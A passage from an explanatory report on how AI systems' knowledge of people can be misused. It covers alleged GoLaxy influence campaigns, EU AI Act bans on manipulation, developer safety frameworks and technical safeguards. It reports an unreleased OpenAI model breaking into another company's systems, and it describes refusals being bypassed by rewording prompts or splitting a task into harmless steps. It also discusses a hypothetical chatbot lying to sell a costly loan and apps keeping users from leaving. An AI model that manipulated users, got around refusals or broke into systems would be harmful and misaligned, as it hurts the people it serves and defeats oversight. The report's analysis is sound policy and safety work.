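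There is little evidence for that last step. The documents do not show how detailed the profiles of American politicians are, or what GoLaxy does with them. A profile could be just a list of a senator's public statements on Taiwan, which embassies have long kept. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no sign of a GoLaxy influence campaign in the United States.

There is more evidence of campaigns in Asia. According to the documents, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts during the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law, then spread messages that played down opposition to the law. It also recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters before Taiwan's election in January 2024. The documents don't make clear whether GoPro wrote or sent any of these messages automatically. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of this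 work may have involved little generative AI.

GoLaxy denies nearly all of these allegations. It told The New York Times that it had not built a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, had not worked on Hong Kong or elections, and had no ties to any government agency. After the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. Former US officials said that American intelligence had confirmed GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese security agencies. Axios, in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), could not independently verify the documents, which were not yet public.

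Even if the papers are genuine, they partly consist of GoLaxy's claims about its own propaganda tools, and the company has good reason to exaggerate what those tools can do. The only campaign with a clear outcome seems to have failed. GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies, but public opposition still forced the government to abandon its "zero Covid" policy. In Taiwan, the party that Beijing opposed stayed in power but was weakened, and experts disagree about whether GoLaxy had anything to do with that.

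## Rules and safeguards against the misuse of psychological knowledge

A company, a propagandist and a chatbot that has learned to flatter can all misuse what AI systems have learned about people, and most safeguards restrain only one of the three. Laws work best against companies, which can be located and fined. Limits on copying posts hinder outsiders such as propagandists, while changes to training and monitoring act on the system itself.

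### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act is the world's first law to ban certain uses of AI outright, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Two of the bans in Article 5 of the Act concern manipulation, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. The first, Article 5(1)(a), applies only to AI systems that meet four conditions.

1. It uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
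2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) gives the example of sounds or images that influence shoppers without their noticing.

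The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no trickery. The exploitation must have the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a system is illegal only if it meets every condition of a ban.

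Suppose a lender's chatbot reads messages such as "my rent is due on Friday" and infers that a customer is desperate. The customer qualifies for both of the lender's €1,000 loans, one costing €1,150 to repay and the other €1,900.

| What the chatbot does | Manipulation, 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the cheaper loan because the customer is short of money | Legal | Legal |
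| Offers only the expensive loan, with accurate terms | Probably legal, since it uses no trick | Possibly illegal |
| Says falsely that the cheaper loan has sold out | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| Tells a rich customer a similar lie that costs him €20 | Legal, since the harm is small | Legal, since he has no listed vulnerability |

The case in the second row would be the hardest to judge. The lender could say that the customer needed money, read the terms and agreed to them. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot distorted the decision and that losing €750 is significant harm for this customer. The Act's preamble helps the regulator a little, because it covers harm that builds up over time and mentions extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable situation.

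Both bans cover effects as well as aims, so the lender could violate them even if nobody there wanted to hurt customers. It is less clear how the word "purposefully" in the first ban applies if training produced the lie and no person asked for it.

The second ban covers economic situations such as poverty, but it omits many of the personality traits that researchers try to infer, such as being trusting, anxious or disagreeable. A chatbot that exploited those traits would probably be prohibited only under the first ban, which requires a manipulative technique. The companion apps that try to stop users from leaving may well use such techniques, but a regulator would struggle to classify an extra 90 seconds of chat as significant harm.

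Regulators find it as hard as experimenters do to prove that someone would otherwise have decided differently. The best evidence would probably be the company's records, particularly if it had tested several sales approaches on similar customers.

### Enforcement and data protection

No regulator seems to have announced a penalty under either ban by December 2026, but the authorities have had little time. The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforcement from 2 August 2025, while a 2026 European Commission report says the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still choosing their authorities. The dates differ because the Act's penalties took effect a year before most of its supervision rules.

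The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has also been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, may help more people because it doesn't require significant harm. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a company's guesses about them. If the lender has stored the note "desperate for money", the customer can ask for a copy, have it corrected if it is wrong, and stop the lender from using it for direct marketing.

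EU law gives extra protection to data about some subjects, such as health, religion, political views and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this protection also covers facts from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an inference that a user is depressed should count as health data. Data about debt, loneliness or gullibility doesn't get this extra protection, though it might be more useful for fraud.

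These rights also work best for written records. If a chatbot infers something about a user during a conversation and the company never saves the inference, the user has no record to request or correct.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs what the company must measure before it releases a model. The first version, which OpenAI wrote largely in December 2023, tracked four types of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. By April 2025 the company's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that month.

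OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that persuasion does not meet its criteria for a tracked risk. Such a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI doesn't say which of its criteria persuasion fails to meet. Researchers can measure changes of opinion, but a ten-point shift in views on pensions is little evidence of whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A pandemic would also meet the threshold for severe harm more easily than a swindle would. If manipulation cost each victim $500, there would have to be 400 million victims for the damage to reach $200 billion.

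OpenAI also argues that many persuasion risks need remedies from society as a whole, and cites its support for technology and laws to label where AI content came from. Such labels might expose a fake video, but they would do little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot and trusts it.

Instead of the old category, OpenAI relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even among the risks OpenAI had marked for further research. He added that other companies' frameworks had never included it.

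European rules have since brought the subject back. A sample policy by the evaluation organisation METR, written to fit the EU's code of practice for advanced models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to comply with that code, has the same four categories and sets out levels of danger for all of them except manipulation. OpenAI says it is at an early stage in assessing this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

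Monitoring after release can catch a network of fake accounts that posts similar messages. It is less suited to catching a model that subtly misleads people in private conversations, since each one may look like ordinary advice.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun a new version after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it rated its Astra model's hacking ability, and no replacement seems to have appeared since. The reported reasons for the rewrite concern hacking and control of OpenAI's own models, so the new version may not restore persuasion as a risk it covers.

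OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a new section on using memory and personalisation in proportion to the task. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may consider that they once asked for predictable hours, as long as it mentions this assumption and lets them correct it. The model also shouldn't adopt a political or other viewpoint merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

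OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the updated version much like the previous one and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it has since linked to its experiments on manipulation in three countries. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* seems to be 3.1 (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this would probably add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind would then have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly.

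The company gives no number for the threshold and calls it exploratory. The company also allows a release if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, because one more such model would add little risk. Each company's caution therefore depends partly on how cautious its competitors are.

The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by people who use or steal a model. This definition leaves out a developer that uses its own model to exploit customers. A model that manipulates people for its own ends would fall under separate rules on loss of control. Those rules cover stealth and the model's awareness of its surroundings, but they set no threshold for persuasive skill.

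Anthropic's main rule on manipulation is in the constitution it wrote for Claude. Under the January 2026 version, Claude must never manipulate users psychologically against their own interests, even if the business that deploys it asks for this. False urgency is one example given, so the rule would forbid the lender's chatbot from inventing a deadline. Unlike Google DeepMind's threshold, the rule applies to weak models too, but it works only as far as training has made Claude follow it.

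### Technical options

Engineers can limit what a system knows about people or what others can do with that knowledge.

| Measure | Company that runs the system | Outsider | System with a harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember less | Works if it also deletes its own records | Leaves less for a thief to steal | Can still infer traits from the current chat |
| Let users see and correct inferences | Makes secret profiling harder | No effect on profiles built elsewhere | May reveal what it has saved |
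| Restrict bulk access to posts | No effect on its own data | Makes mass profiling slower and dearer | Slows it only if it needs those posts |
| Train on less material about people | Can retrain the model on its own data | Can use another model | Limits it directly, if the training works |

Having AI systems remember less about users might reduce flattery, which increased when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models a profile of the user. It seems likely to reduce persuasion only slightly, since profiles made models little more persuasive in the largest experiment. It also would not hide much about users, because a model can often work out someone's gender and country from a small part of their chats.

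Forgetting also makes an assistant less useful. A tutor needs to remember that a pupil confuses area with perimeter, and someone with a chronic illness may not want to explain it every morning. Expiry dates could reduce this problem if the system kept the record of the illness but deleted a mention of a bad week at work.

**Showing people what the system has inferred.** For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, makes inferences about them and links each inference to the messages behind it. In a May 2026 study, 18 American users rated 215 of these inferences. Each participant chose one inference from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, and the tool added the most sensitive of those left in each category.

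Most participants were more curious than upset. Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Their comfort depended as much on surprise as on content. One woman who read that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Inferences that people found intrusive but unsurprising scored 3.2 for comfort, while those that were both intrusive and surprising scored 1.7.

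Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. One participant had pasted a job description into the chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. Participants wanted to correct such errors. When an inference was accurate but private, they more often wanted to restrict who could use it, and they wanted some inferences to expire.

| Who would use the inference | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
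|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

People were thus most comfortable with the company that holds the most information about them, because they had chosen to deal with it. Their comfort is a poor guide to safety, since that company is also best placed to exploit the information. The participants were few, and mostly young and familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT may not make the same ones.

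Monteiro and colleagues didn't test whether seeing an inference protects anyone from manipulation. The virtual reality experiment by Wei and colleagues weakly suggests that it might, because the chatbot's advantage shrank once people knew about the sensing. With the Harvard group's live display, users could edit what a model appeared to assume about them and change its answers.

When users correct errors in their profiles, the profiles become more accurate, which helps a dishonest assistant as much as an honest one. A right to delete an inference, or to forbid its use in selling, avoids this problem. Requiring permission for every use would give people more control, but they would probably soon start to click "yes" without reading.

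Lermen and colleagues, who used language models to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, recommend that websites limit how many posts a program can read, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. They expect this to make large attacks more expensive, but didn't test it.

Limiting how many posts each account can read would hinder mass profiling more than the targeting of one person. In the secret experiment on Reddit, a model guessed people's traits from their last 100 posts and comments. If a website let each account read 1,000 posts a day, one account could collect enough to profile ten people a day. The limit would hardly affect a stalker with a single victim. Someone who wanted to profile 100,000 people would need 100 accounts for 100 days, which might deter a small gang but not a government. Copies of old posts would also remain available. The limits would hamper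 honest researchers too, including those who look for propaganda campaigns.

AI companies can also train models to refuse such work and watch for customers who attempt it. Lermen and colleagues report that their agents sometimes refused, but that small changes to the instructions bypassed the refusals. An attacker can also split the job into harmless-looking steps, such as summarising a profile and ranking a list of candidates. Models that anyone can download have no such monitoring, and their users can undo the training that makes them refuse.

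**Leaving people out of the training data** is the most direct form of the original proposal to avoid models of humans, and nobody seems to have tested it on a modern chatbot. Removing psychology textbooks would not be enough, because models learn about people from almost everything people write, including the questions and ratings that developers use in post-training.

Filtering training data is more likely to work for narrow technical subjects, such as how to make a particular virus more dangerous, than for psychology, because most writing never mentions those subjects. Even if a filter did remove psychological knowledge, a company could restore it by training the model on records of its customers' choices.

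Withholding psychological knowledge from AI systems would also make those that work with people much less useful. A tutor that doesn't understand people can't tell a bored pupil from a confused one, and a chatbot that can't recognise despair won't direct a suicidal user to help. The loss would matter less for a program that designs computer chips.

Developers may have more success looking for misuse of psychological knowledge in a model's internal activity. After the break-in, OpenAI began running classifiers on the internal activity of its most capable models during training to catch signs of dangerous behaviour. Constantin reports that the classifiers sample every token, are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and add about 20% to the computing power required.

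A similar monitor for manipulation would face the difficulty Garrabrant described, because an assistant has to reason about its users to help them. The monitor would have to distinguish a model that detects a customer's worry about rent and suggests a cheaper loan from one that detects the same worry and hides the cheaper loan.
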